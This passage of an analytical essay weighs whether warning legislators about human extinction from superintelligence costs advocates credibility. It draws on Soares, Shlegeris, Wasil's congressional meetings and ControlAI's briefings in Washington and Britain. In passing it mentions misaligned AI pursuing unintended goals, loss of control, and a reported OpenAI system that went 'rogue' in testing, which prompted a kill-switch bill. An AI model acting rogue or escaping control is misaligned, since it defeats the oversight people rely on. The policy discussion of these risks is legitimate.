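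Leicht also argues that the experts had lost their neutrality. Anyone could quickly look up which side a person had taken on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and in a polarised setting that was enough to discredit many of them. Republicans saw AI safety as regulation from the Biden years. Democrats hadn't taken up the cause, so AI safety was hurt by its association with them without gaining much support. Voters told pollsters they liked safety rules, but ranked other issues far higher.

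The loss of credibility that Leicht describes comes mostly from reputation and party politics, and a speaker could suffer it without mentioning extinction. Changing the words might not help. Leicht imagines a "head of AI security" who takes to Congress the same proposals he made as a "head of AI safety", and expects people to recognise him quickly. He thinks advocates must give up some of their old demands before a new name will convince anyone. Parts of his account are out of date. He saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026, but Solender found many of them promising to take up AI if they won control of Congress.

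### The case for candour

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, agrees with Leicht that listeners notice when advocates disguise their agenda, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that advocates should keep the agenda but state it openly. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people who work on AI, especially those in policy, to say what they believe about its dangers "loudly and often".

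Soares argues that people are very good at reading social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief teaches listeners that it is shameful, while one who treats the danger as serious and widely recognised makes listeners feel free to do the same. He uses "courage" to refer to what a person says, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash. He would be happy for an advocate to tell a senator that the senator needn't agree, offer to discuss the reasons at any time, and work with the senator on other things in the meantime.

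If Soares is right, cautious briefers may have mentioned extinction nervously, got a poor reaction and blamed the word when their nervousness was at fault. An experimenter could test this by having actors deliver the same warning either confidently or apologetically. Without such a test, the theory is too hard to disprove, because its supporters can blame any bad meeting on the speaker's lack of courage.

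Soares also argues that mild proposals look suspicious next to an extreme claim. He asks why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose annual reports. Listeners may not be able to say what is wrong, but they sense that something is "fishy". Raw Story reported a similar remark by Rick Scott, who said that people with families shouldn't build something that will kill their families. Scott compared the companies' claim with their conduct and concluded that they didn't mean it. His remark supports Soares's account of how listeners react, but it suggests that plain words won't help a speaker whose behaviour contradicts them.

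The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues against raising issues such as lost jobs, bioterrorism or data centers' water use in place of extinction. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, says that arguments from issues the speaker considers secondary tend to come out slightly wrong, and that a listener who notices will decide the speaker is either confused or not being fully honest. Credibility depends on being judged both clear-thinking and honest, so on this account the softer message can also damage it.

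Soares thinks the softer message is also unnecessary, mainly because his own frank meetings and dinners with elected officials have gone well. He also thinks there may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones. This last point depends on how soon superintelligence is expected, so someone who expects it in thirty years could accept everything else he says and still prefer the gradual approach.

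Soares argues that substitute issues may also lead to the wrong policy, because a rule against deepfakes does not stop a company from building superintelligence. The LessWrong post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* had illustrated this objection in 2023 with a hypothetical case in which advocates persuade a government to act against AI systems that help people make biological weapons. The companies then spend heavily on the problem and solve it, for instance by removing dangerous biology from the training data. Having complied with the law, they continue to build more powerful systems.

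The advocates would then have to go back to officials and explain that the country still can't have the benefits of AI, for reasons they had never mentioned. The officials would learn that the advocates had worried about extinction all along. According to the post, a plan is bad if it would fail as soon as a newspaper revealed the motive behind it. In a comment under his essay, Soares likewise says that talking only about biological weapons "spends down future credibility".

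On this argument, credibility should be measured beyond the first meeting. Suppose a speaker who warns of extinction loses 0.5 points of credibility at that meeting, on a scale from 1 to 7. A speaker with a softer message loses nothing that day, but loses 2 points if the staffer later discovers what the speaker was really worried about. The softer message is better for the speaker's credibility only if the chance of discovery is below 25%, since 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Leicht's remark about quick searches suggests that the chance may be high for anyone with a public record. But the 2-point loss is also a guess, and staffers may hardly mind the discovery.

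One commenter on the 2023 post argued that people in politics constantly say things because their side says them, so an official would hardly be shocked to find that an advocate had held something back. The commenter also saw no conflict between pushing for modest rules and mentioning extinction when it was politically useful, and thought that contacts made now would help later. The post's author has since added notes saying that they changed their mind twice and that the post no longer fully represents their views.

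The post also argues that, even if officials are forgiving, speakers who switch to a more acceptable danger may end up speaking outside their expertise. One group's web page predicted that criminals would use AI to hack everything and shut down the internet, causing society to collapse. The post's author, who admits to not being a cybersecurity expert, thought an expert would see at once that the group didn't understand the subject. The group made changes after the author complained. A staffer can check a claim about hacking with a colleague, so an exaggerated claim on a familiar subject may be riskier for the speaker than a strange claim that nobody in the office can assess.

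Events in Congress in 2025 complicate the case against substitute issues. Senator Cruz and others had sought a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, and in July the Senate removed the measure from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025) that the ban's opponents had hardly mentioned existential risk aloud. They had talked about children, privacy, copyright and the power of big technology companies. Mowshowitz still agreed with Soares that anyone trying to pass a good bill should give the real reasons for it. He thought blocking a bad bill was different, because every objection counts, whoever holds it.

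A commenter replied that the obvious lesson was the opposite, to build a large coalition around whatever other people care about. But members of such a coalition can leave once they get what they want. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* notes that Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose change of mind was decisive, had been willing to compromise while she thought the measure would spare laws on child safety and the use of artists' likenesses. If it had, advocates worried about extinction might have lost her vote.

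### Replies to Soares

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, was the main sceptic in the comments under Soares's essay. He agreed that a speaker shouldn't seem ashamed, and thought confidence helps because it lets the listener relax and voice their true objections. But he thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't share it. The listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, doesn't know how many people disagree, or is an ideologue. Shlegeris prefers to say which claims are easier to accept. For example, he presents "AI is a huge deal" as a simpler point than the idea that AI might want to take what belongs to humans.

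Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to feign certainty. He worried that specialists argue over whether the chance of disaster is 25% or over 90%, and then sound hesitant when an official asks how bad things are. He thought they could instead begin with their shared view that companies are building superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. Shlegeris doubted that specialists' hesitancy explained much. He suggested that safety advocates who work at AI companies confuse the public more.

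Another commenter, who disagreed with Soares about much else, pointed out that a plain statement needn't be as extreme as the title of his book. A person can say without embarrassment that the existential risk is real and that society should do more about it, if that is what they think. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may honestly not want to say "this should stop", because they can imagine badly designed bans that make things worse. Candid speakers therefore won't all give the same message, and an experiment that compares "everyone will die" with a talk about cyberattacks would test Soares's candid message but not the one many of his colleagues would give.

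There was more agreement about arguments from low probabilities. One commenter feared that an extinction warning would remind people of an argument they have learned to distrust, that they must act on even a tiny chance because the consequences would be so large. People hear this argument often, on many subjects, and ignore it to protect themselves. Soares replied that advocates do "a bunch of damage" when they argue this way while believing that the danger is substantial. So a speaker who understates the probability might sound less credible than one who states it in full. An experimenter could easily test this by keeping extinction as the outcome and changing only the stated chance.

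Shlegeris and Soares also disagreed about why officials had become more receptive. Shlegeris thought it was almost entirely because AI had improved, which shifted the Overton window, the range of positions that people can voice in politics without seeming absurd. Soares partly credited blunt speakers who had spent two years in meetings, and said officials had been surprisingly open since he began meeting staffers in the summer of 2023. Comparison with a place that has seen the same progress in AI but has had no blunt speakers would help test the two explanations, but neither man offered one.

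### One defeat and two lessons

SB 1047 began partly with a conversation about existential risk. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story*, someone asked a woman who knew about the subject to explain it to a California state senator. Months later she heard that he had taken her words to heart and was thinking hard about how to help.

Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* explains that the bill that followed, at least in an early form, required companies to protect their largest models from theft, to be able to shut them down, and to test whether they could do great harm. The harms included helping terrorists to build weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause more than $500 million in damage, and AI systems going rogue. Not all supporters emphasized rogue AI. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* based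 its case on "mass harm" and damage to the economy, and its signatories said they disagreed about which risks were most concerning.

The legislature passed a weakened version of the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. One of its drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been a little weaker. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, and the friend took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong.

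Soares blamed the same defeat on cautious messaging. He cited Cruz, who said regulation would put the country behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench existing companies. Soares concluded that politicians had taken the bill for an attempt at regulatory capture in an ordinary young industry, because nobody had told them clearly that it was about survival.

This reading has problems. Cruz and Vance were federal politicians and had no vote on a California bill. Some critics also objected to the bill's effects, whatever its purpose. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* called it a light attack on the foundations of the digital economy, because it threatened the liability waivers that open-source software relies on. A clearer statement about extinction wouldn't have removed that objection. And in September 2026, after Anthropic employees had said explicitly that AI could kill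 everyone, Cruz again talked about companies seeking protection from competitors. Plain language alone didn't change his interpretation, though an independent speaker might have done better, since those warnings came from inside the industry.

The friend's reading is also incomplete. The legislature passed the bill, so most of the people who voted on it found the message acceptable. One governor then rejected it after heavy lobbying by AI companies and investors. Shlegeris argued that a tougher bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposition to support. But the friend's weaker version might have failed too, because a company that dislikes regulation may fight even a mild bill to prevent a precedent.

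The veto can't settle the dispute because the cautious and candid theories predicted it about equally well. Soares acknowledges that the evidence "didn't actually discriminate between our views". Comparing the vetoed bill with one that explicitly named extinction, in a similar legislature at about the same time, would help, but nobody introduced such a bill.

The two sides may not have disagreed about the bill's chances. Soares recalls telling the drafters that an explicit version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he allows that hindsight may have affected his memory. The friend cared about whether the bill would pass, whereas Soares cared about what politicians would believe years later. Neither of them measured whether the people who promoted the bill lost credibility. Leicht thinks they did, but he attributes this to their taking a side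 in a bitter fight, which a more explicit bill would also have required.

The friend later said that the praise for Soares's book was "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would accept. But they still weren't sure that a bolder bill would have been wise, because what works in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

### Self-censorship

If advocates never mention extinction because they expect it to cost them credibility, nobody learns whether it would have. The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, gives an example in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). About ten civil society organisations wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. Most had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI and privately took catastrophic risk seriously. The final text referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" without naming any, not even cyberattacks.

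The organisations wanted the document to gain them access to policymakers, and feared that if it named a risk senior officials didn't believe in, the officials would dismiss it without reading the rest. CeSIA argued for naming the risks. After hesitating for two weeks, it declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named them. Its head calls the others' choice not to name the risks "a defensible bet". CeSIA has made similar choices, such as removing the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which its head now considers a mistake.

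The two submissions aren't a test of the two messages, because a coalition sent one and a single think tank sent the other. The account doesn't include officials' responses to either.

CeSIA's head also counted terms in 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. The string "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, or about 34%. Only 32 discussed biological risks. "Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" each appeared in 15, and "takeover" appeared in one.

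These counts came from matching exact strings, so they miss organisations that made the same point in other words. A commenter found that about 7% of the submissions, or roughly 107, raised loss-of-control concerns. CeSIA's head read the submissions that a search had flagged for AI pursuing its own goals and found that only about ten, under 1% of the total, described the danger in existential terms, such as extinction or human disempowerment. The figure for "takeover" alone makes the subject look almost entirely absent because it leaves out submissions that came close to it.

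The counts show how rarely officials encounter the warning in this setting, but not why. Some organisations may have omitted it out of caution, as the joint submission did. Many others probably work on subjects such as education or human rights and have no view about extinction, or have considered the idea and rejected it.

When advocates avoid mentioning extinction because they expect a bad reception, their silence distorts the record of how listeners react. Those who do speak plainly are likely to be people who expect a good reception, perhaps because they are famous or have friends in the office, and their meetings may go well for those reasons. A less prominent advocate who used the same words could do much worse, but the advocates most likely to be received badly have decided not to try.

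Self-censorship could also make the warning more damaging to the speaker's credibility, because each organisation that stays quiet to protect its own reputation makes the next speaker look a little stranger. In the worked example, the staffer expected a reliable visitor to speak up with probability 0.9 if the claim were true. Suppose the staffer has noticed that serious organisations hardly ever mention extinction, and lowers that figure to 0.3. After the warning, the staffer who starts at 0.20 then puts the visitor's reliability at about 0.50 instead of 0.72, and belief in the claim also ends near 0.50.

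The head of CeSIA concedes that speaking out has real drawbacks. International bodies invite the think tank to technical and diplomatic meetings because it looks like a serious organisation, and purely activist groups have less access. The policy analyst Dean Ball has said that talking about very powerful AI is impolite, and even a little discrediting, in global policy circles, because some people hear "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. CeSIA's head thinks it can still make sense to leave catastrophic risk out of a first meeting if the request doesn't depend on understanding it. The proposed solution is a division of labour, in which some groups speak bluntly from outside and others keep their access. That might protect the insiders' credibility, unless officials ask them whether they agree with the outside groups.

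## Reports from people who brief Congress

Only a few of the people who have warned Congress about AI have published accounts of their meetings. These accounts can show that a reaction occurs, and sometimes suggest why, but they can't show how common it is or how listeners would have reacted to a different message. What each speaker said also matters, because someone who barely mentioned extinction can't report much about how staffers react to it.

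### Wasil's meetings in 2023

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath discuss the 50 to 70 meetings that Akash Wasil had with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. Wasil was working on policy at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the group behind that year's statement on extinction risk, which he had helped to draft. He had little political experience beyond student activities at Harvard. The trip was his own idea, and CAIS approved it.

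Wasil first consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most people he asked had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Several encouraged him, but one fairly prominent person told him outright not to go. This caution reflected an older attitude. A commenter under the dialogue wrote that before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many people in the field believed "you will look weird/crazy" if you talked to policymakers about extinction from AI. The commenter didn't know how true this had been, and hardly anyone could have known if so few people had tried it.

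He got his meetings by sending a mass email to staffers who covered technology. The short email introduced CAIS in a line or two and mentioned that he was preparing a response to a federal request for comments on AI accountability. The number of replies impressed him, though he gives no response rate, and he doubts he could have arranged so many meetings on any other subject. The staffers who replied presumably had some interest in AI, and the invitation they accepted sounded like ordinary policy work.

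Most of the staffers were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, who are more junior. They usually wanted Wasil to begin. He said he focused on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined some ideas for regulation, including a licensing system, and paused for questions. After CAIS published its statement, he also cited it. Some staffers then asked about extinction. Others asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China.

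Wasil met less scepticism than he had expected. Most staffers had no firm opinion about AI risk, and many could easily see how AI might threaten global security. A few said they worried about something like Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and were glad that other people were working on it. The typical staffer, though, was busy with many other priorities and desperate for someone to explain the basics, such as what a large language model is or how many companies build the most advanced systems. Staffers were grateful for this help, which probably improved their opinion of him whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

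Wasil says staffers often seemed genuinely concerned about extinction but had no plans to work on it and didn't expect their member to either. In about 10% of offices, or roughly five to seven, the staffer said the member was very interested and might introduce a bill or play a central part in someone else's. He counted about four staffers, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation. He thinks finding them was probably the most valuable result of the trip.

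Wasil knew that staffers wouldn't tell him he had wasted their time, so he looked for actions that took some effort. Some staffers introduced him to colleagues or sent him work their offices were drafting, and he met two members of Congress this way. This is good evidence that those staffers found him credible. But it came from a minority of meetings, and there is little evidence of what the other staffers thought.

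Many staffers asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation for his licensing proposal. He didn't, and he concluded that people "take you more seriously" if you bring some. This is one of his few direct remarks about credibility, and it has nothing to do with extinction. Another commenter explained that staffers get annoyed when a visitor brings them an unfamiliar problem and expects them to think of the solution. Wasil also wished he had carried a one-page summary from the start and written something much shorter than his response to the government, which ran to more than 20 pages.

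### How blunt was he?

Wasil included loss of control, superintelligence and AI that improves itself in a longer list of threats, but rarely made them his main point. His good reception is therefore weak evidence about how policymakers respond to blunt warnings. It is evidence against the most extreme version of the cautious view, that any mention of extinction ends the conversation, because when he cited a statement about extinction, staffers responded by asking for more.

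The statement came out partway through his trip, so he met similar staffers within the same few weeks, first without a public warning from eminent scientists to cite and then with one. A change in how often he got introductions would have been a clue to how explicit talk of extinction, backed by famous names, affected his credibility, but he doesn't report the meetings before and after the statement separately. Even if he had, practice might have explained any improvement.

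By the time of the dialogue, Wasil already thought he should have stressed loss of control and superintelligence more. In a later review of it, he wrote that visitors no longer needed to persuade officials that AI mattered for national security. He advised them to explain specific dangers, especially misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. He thought misalignment was the main reason that Washington's usual response to a dangerous technology, developing it first, would fail with AI. He also recommended fitting the argument to the listener by appealing to American interests rather than humanity's. Wasil is an experienced briefer, but he doesn't support this advice with a second round of meetings.

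Wasil expected that some people in Washington would lose influence, or what he called "seriousness points", if they said everything they believed. But he was surprised by how strongly the AI safety community there discouraged him and his peers from being direct. The only damage he describes to his own reputation was within that community, where rumours spread that he had gone to Congress without properly consulting others. He disputes this. So a briefer may keep quiet to stay on good terms with allies, and an outsider could easily mistake that for fear of how legislators would react.

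He concluded more broadly that the Overton window was "extremely wide", because Congress had not yet settled its views on AI and many people genuinely wanted to learn. A commenter who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington in 2018 disagreed, writing that many staffers are "hired for skill at pretending that they're listening". They also thought that the least powerful members are the easiest to meet, and that those members' offices work hard to seem influential. But they agreed that staffers were unusually curious about AI at the time. The commenter had left domestic AI policy years earlier and had no figure for how many staffers only pretend to listen.

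Wasil and the commenter who criticized him may not have disagreed much. Wasil's meetings suggest that extinction was within the Overton window in the summer of 2023, but this didn't mean that any action would follow. He noted that most bills die somewhere in the process for "rather boring reasons", and agreed with the commenter that committees, which he had hardly discussed, are extremely important.

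A friend's account of another advocate's meetings, including the one with the staffer who nodded for 20 minutes, gives slightly more direct evidence of how staffers react to a warning about loss of control. The advocate preferred to describe companies racing towards AI that nobody could control. He thought most staffers listened well and considered his remarks critically. The friend doesn't say how many staffers the advocate met or whether any contacted him again.

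### Soares's dinner and his endorsements

Soares offers evidence from people who outrank most of Wasil's staffers. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner with an elected official he doesn't name. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that their worries were "much bigger than that". The official feared that AI would improve itself until superintelligence wiped out humanity, and thought this might begin in as little as three years.

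The guests had badly misjudged the official. Soares says they told him afterwards how surprised they were, and have spoken more frankly at later meetings he attended. But the official already believed the warning and, as in the earlier worked example, a listener who already finds a claim likely has little reason to think less of the speaker for making it. The dinner therefore can't show how someone new to the idea would have judged a person who gave the warning.

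Soares says he has heard the objection that officials probably say what they think their supporters want to hear. The objection doesn't fit this case especially well, since the official went far beyond anything the guests had said. But Soares was at the table, and the official may well have known his views. The objection is hard to check because Soares isn't free to share all the details of such dinners.

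Soares's other evidence comes from the endorsements he and Yudkowsky sought for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose message was blunt. He recalls approaching only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they didn't have time, which Soares concedes might have been a polite refusal. In the published praise, Jon Wolfsthal, a former special assistant to the president for national security affairs, called the book "a compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity.

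Five out of seven is about 71%, but the sample is very small. Even if Soares had picked the seven at random from the profession, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would praise the book would run from about 29% to 96%. He didn't pick them at random, and he had no reason to approach people he expected to be hostile. Still, the result surprised him, and it would be odd if blunt talk of extinction reliably made people in national security think less of the speaker.

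Famous people who received a cold email seldom replied, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Almost everyone with a slight personal connection to the authors reacted well, and most offered a solid endorsement. The authors tried to keep a table of all their attempts, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate an overall success rate. Soares also had a strong interest in how the book was received, and the essay that reports these results asks readers to preorder it.

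A person asked to endorse a book has hours to follow its argument. If an extinction warning sounds mad because the listener is missing steps in the argument, a book has room to supply them that a half-hour meeting lacks. The endorsements could therefore be sound evidence about warnings that come with a full explanation, but weak evidence about warnings given in ten minutes.

### Private praise, public silence

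Some members of Congress praised the book to its authors in private, but when Soares wrote his essay in 2025, none was willing to praise it publicly. They may have been polite in private, as staffers are. Or they may have meant the praise and feared what voters and colleagues would think if they repeated it. In that case, the authors kept their credibility with these members, and a briefer could do well in every meeting but still get no public support because the listeners fear for their own reputations.

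MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes the same gap among a wider group. Its writer had thought that many people found the threat of extinction credible but far fewer would say so publicly, least of all by endorsing a book with that title. After collecting praise from scientists and academics, the writer still thought this was true, but perhaps "much less true" than before. Academics don't face voters, so the gap could be closing for them but not for legislators.

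At least one member of Congress has since embraced the book. Rep. Brad Sherman's office announced a bill on AI research and threats and wrote that the book's title summed up the risk, and that Sherman had developed the bill in consultation with Soares. Sherman also held up the book at a congressional hearing and recommended it. But he had given a speech about the dangers of superintelligence in 2007, long before the book came out. His case shows that a blunt speaker can win the trust of a legislator who is already worried, and that such a legislator will act.

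### ControlAI's American briefings

ControlAI has briefed the most congressional offices, and its message is the bluntest. It tells members of Congress and their staff that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that governments should prohibit its development worldwide. It won't support policies that leave out the risk of extinction, such as moratoriums on data centers.

lgonza and a co-author wrote in May 2026 that ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees. Congress has 535 voting members. If all the offices belonged to members, the group had reached about 17% of them, and it had briefed about 3% of the members in person. The co-authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They declare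 this conflict of interest themselves, and their estimate of the number of offices matches what ControlAI reported in March.

These figures show that a small team with an extreme-sounding message can get meetings with many offices. Staffers talk to one another, so if the group had become widely ridiculed, offices would probably have started turning it down. A very large and general loss of credibility is therefore unlikely, but the figures can't rule out a moderate one, because a staffer may accept a first meeting out of courtesy or curiosity, before hearing anything that might change their opinion. The number of offices that invited ControlAI back would be much stronger evidence.

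Published outcomes are harder to find. ControlAI's American page gives the number of briefings and of messages constituents have sent to elected officials through its tools (more than 195,000), but not the number of members who took a position or acted after a briefing. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* credits the group's work with parliamentary debates in Britain and hearings in Canada, and announces plans to expand in the United States. The group also publishes a sign-up rate for British legislators. It may be too early for American results, since an office can take a long time to act and ControlAI's British campaign is older. But a group seeking donors has a strong reason to publicise successes, so the lack of an American count suggests that ControlAI did not yet have many to report.

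If members begin to act, ControlAI will have trouble showing that its briefings were the reason. *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (Reuters, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI had disclosed that one of its systems went rogue during testing. Lawmakers proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal authorities halt AI models, and six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits. Some of these lawmakers may have heard from ControlAI or another group beforehand, and that might have prepared them to take the incident seriously. But they might also have made the same proposals without ever meeting an advocate.

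### Politico and the funded fellows

Some people in Washington were unhappy that these warnings were getting through. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about existential risk. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, reporting that there were more than a dozen fellows. Three worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation. Another, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Blumenthal.

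The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or the federal government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service is one organisation that places such fellows. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, it finds people with technical expertise and helps them get posts for a year or two, to help policymakers keep up with new technology. Its initial funder was Open Philanthropy, an early backer of OpenAI.

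Critics objected to the source of the fellows' funding. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He described the AI industry as inserting its own staffers into Congress. Critics also complained that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

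Stretton objects to the messenger, and could have done so even if the fellows had worked on copyright and never mentioned extinction. The complaint about distraction concerns the message, or at least how much priority it deserves, and would still apply if Congress had paid the fellows itself. In practice people combine the two objections. Someone who suspects the funder's motives may decide that talk of distant dangers is a way to protect AI companies from regulation, and so discount the speaker.

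An experiment could separate these effects by varying both the speaker's funding and the subject. Suppose, using invented ratings, that listeners score an independent speaker's credibility at 5.5 out of 7 after a talk on cyberattacks and 5.3 after one on extinction, while a speaker with industry-linked funding gets 4.8 and 4.0. The extinction warning lowers the independent speaker's rating by 0.2 points and the funded speaker's by 0.8. Someone who had watched only funded speakers would conclude that the warning seriously damages credibility, even though most of the drop comes from combining the warning with industry-linked funding. Real listeners could easily respond this way if the warning makes them wonder who benefits.

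Politico also described a culture clash between the effective altruists who had come to work on AI and others in Washington policy circles. The clash was largely over the messengers' manner and background, and some people on the newcomers' own side saw the same problem. Wasil thought it reasonable to fear that socially inept or politically incompetent newcomers would weaken existing efforts, and he met people who wanted to work on AI policy but lacked a basic understanding of the dangers. The commenter who had tried in 2018 counted themselves among the "socially-inept" people who had failed. If clumsy speakers also tend to be the ones who talk about extinction, observers may blame the subject for a bad impression the speaker would have made anyway.

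Some researchers told Politico anonymously that repetition was steering lawmakers towards these concerns. They meant this as a criticism, but it suggests that legislators were not dismissing the warnings. Wasil, from the other side, also thought that "exposing and re-exposing" staffers to an idea could move it up their list of priorities. Opponents have a reason to exaggerate the influence of a network they dislike, and advocates have a reason to exaggerate their own, but the claim deserves some weight because both sides describe the same mechanism. Repetition would affect belief and attention more than credibility, because people can absorb a claim they keep hearing without thinking any better of those who repeat it.

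The fellows also make it harder to interpret the briefers' reports. Wasil noted that a fellow can have a lot of influence in an office that trusts them as its expert on a subject. Few visitors would think to ask who pays the person they are meeting, so a visitor who met such a fellow might have come away impressed by Congress's open-mindedness after talking to someone who had long been worried about AI. There is no evidence that any of Wasil's four allies were fellows of this kind.

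### Biases the reports share

Nearly all these accounts come from people who wanted the warnings to be well received. Wasil was recommending that readers donate to the Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe's group, and disclosed that he had helped it in its early stages and that its founder was a friend. Soares had a book to sell and wanted to win a long-standing argument, and ControlAI needs money to expand. These interests don't make them dishonest, and Wasil and Soares both volunteer facts that weaken their case. But they chose which reactions to record and how to describe them, and no staffer has published their own account of the same meetings.

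The speakers are self-selected as well as the listeners, because briefers who did badly have little reason to write about it, though an occasional commenter does. Timing also matters, because Wasil arrived a few months after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made offices eager for anyone who could explain AI. He warned that this eagerness might not last.

The largest gap is in what we know about the listeners who gave no clear sign. Suppose that 12 of 60 staffers follow up in a way that shows respect, and the other 48 say something pleasant and are never heard from again. The share who found the speaker credible could be anything from 20%, if all the silent ones were unimpressed, to 100%, if they were all impressed but busy. If a milder message produced the same pattern, its share would have the same range, so the extinction warning could have done up to 80 percentage points better or worse. Narrowing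 the range would require finding out what the silent staffers thought, which more meetings of this kind wouldn't do.

A few conclusions hold despite these problems because each needs only one genuine case. Some congressional staffers will hear about extinction from a stranger and then introduce that stranger to colleagues. At least one elected official has privately held greater fears than the advocates in the meeting dared to mention, and at least one member of Congress has sought advice on a bill from an author of the bluntest book on the subject. It is therefore possible to mention extinction in Washington and keep one's credibility. A sceptic could still argue that the same speakers would have won more allies by talking about cyberattacks.

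The most consistent finding is that people in Congress listen sympathetically and then do not act. The advocates' bias makes this more believable, since none of them wanted to report it. Most of the concerned staffers Wasil spoke with had no plans to do anything, Soares's private admirers in Congress stayed silent in public, and ControlAI has announced no American equivalent of its British list of supporters. Loss of credibility could be one cause, but the staffers gave Wasil a simpler explanation. They said they had a hundred other things to do and were glad that somebody else was working on this one.

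## The UK Parliament briefings: a campaign with counted results

Briefers in Washington mostly couldn't tell a persuaded staffer from a polite one. ControlAI made this easier in Britain by asking more than a hundred legislators the same yes-or-no question, whether they would publicly support a short statement that mentions extinction, and counting how many agreed. The campaign's sign-up rate is the share of briefed legislators who then publicly support the statement, so it takes into account the refusals that an advocate could leave out when describing a good meeting.

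### From one in three to one in two

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed at least 70 parliamentarians. Slightly over a third were MPs, a similar share were peers, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About one in three signed up to the campaign. By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone, and the campaign had more than 100 supporters. In March, Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, put the sign-up rate at about one in two.

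According to lgonza and a co-author, the campaign had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. They give the rate more exactly as 48.5%. Of these signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures.

The pitch may have improved over that year, but the two rates don't show it because they are defined differently. The early rate is the share of legislators García Martínez met who signed when asked. The later one covers ControlAI's whole British campaign and counts only politicians who weren't already supporters when their meeting began, so it leaves out anyone who signed by email without a meeting or agreed in person before the briefing started. Excluding these people makes it a better measure of what briefings achieve.

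Legislators also had longer to make up their minds. A peer who was briefed in April 2025 and signed in October would count as a refusal in the early rate and a success in the later one. If both rates described a single series of briefings, with 70 by the first date and 140 by the second, signatures from briefings would have risen from about 23 to 68. The second 70 briefings would have had a success rate of 64% if they produced all 45 additional signatures. The increase probably came both from those briefings and from legislators in the first 70 who signed late, but the published figures don't separate the two.

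Many of the signatures can't have come from briefings. If each of about 160 meetings had involved one new parliamentarian, and 48.5% of them had signed, the meetings would have produced about 78 signatures, 47 short of the total. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Most of the other 40 or so presumably came through direct correspondence or through colleagues who had already signed.

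### A failed prediction

When ControlAI first showed its statement to several staffers and MPs, they all said that nobody would sign anything "with the word extinction in it". García Martínez found this discouraging and at times believed it. Because the advice came from people who worked in Parliament and knew their colleagues, many campaigners would have changed the wording and never learned that the advice was wrong.

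That prediction was so extreme, though, that a single signature would have refuted it. More than 100 signatures don't refute a milder one, such as that the word would halve the number of supporters. The staffers and MPs may also have been right that legislators were reluctant, but wrong about how long the reluctance would last. García Martínez recalls that the first few supporters were the hardest to win, because they saw more risk in taking a stance when hardly anyone else had. After about ten, support grew in step with the number of briefings. Once there were 40 to 50 supporters, they began introducing the team to colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted.

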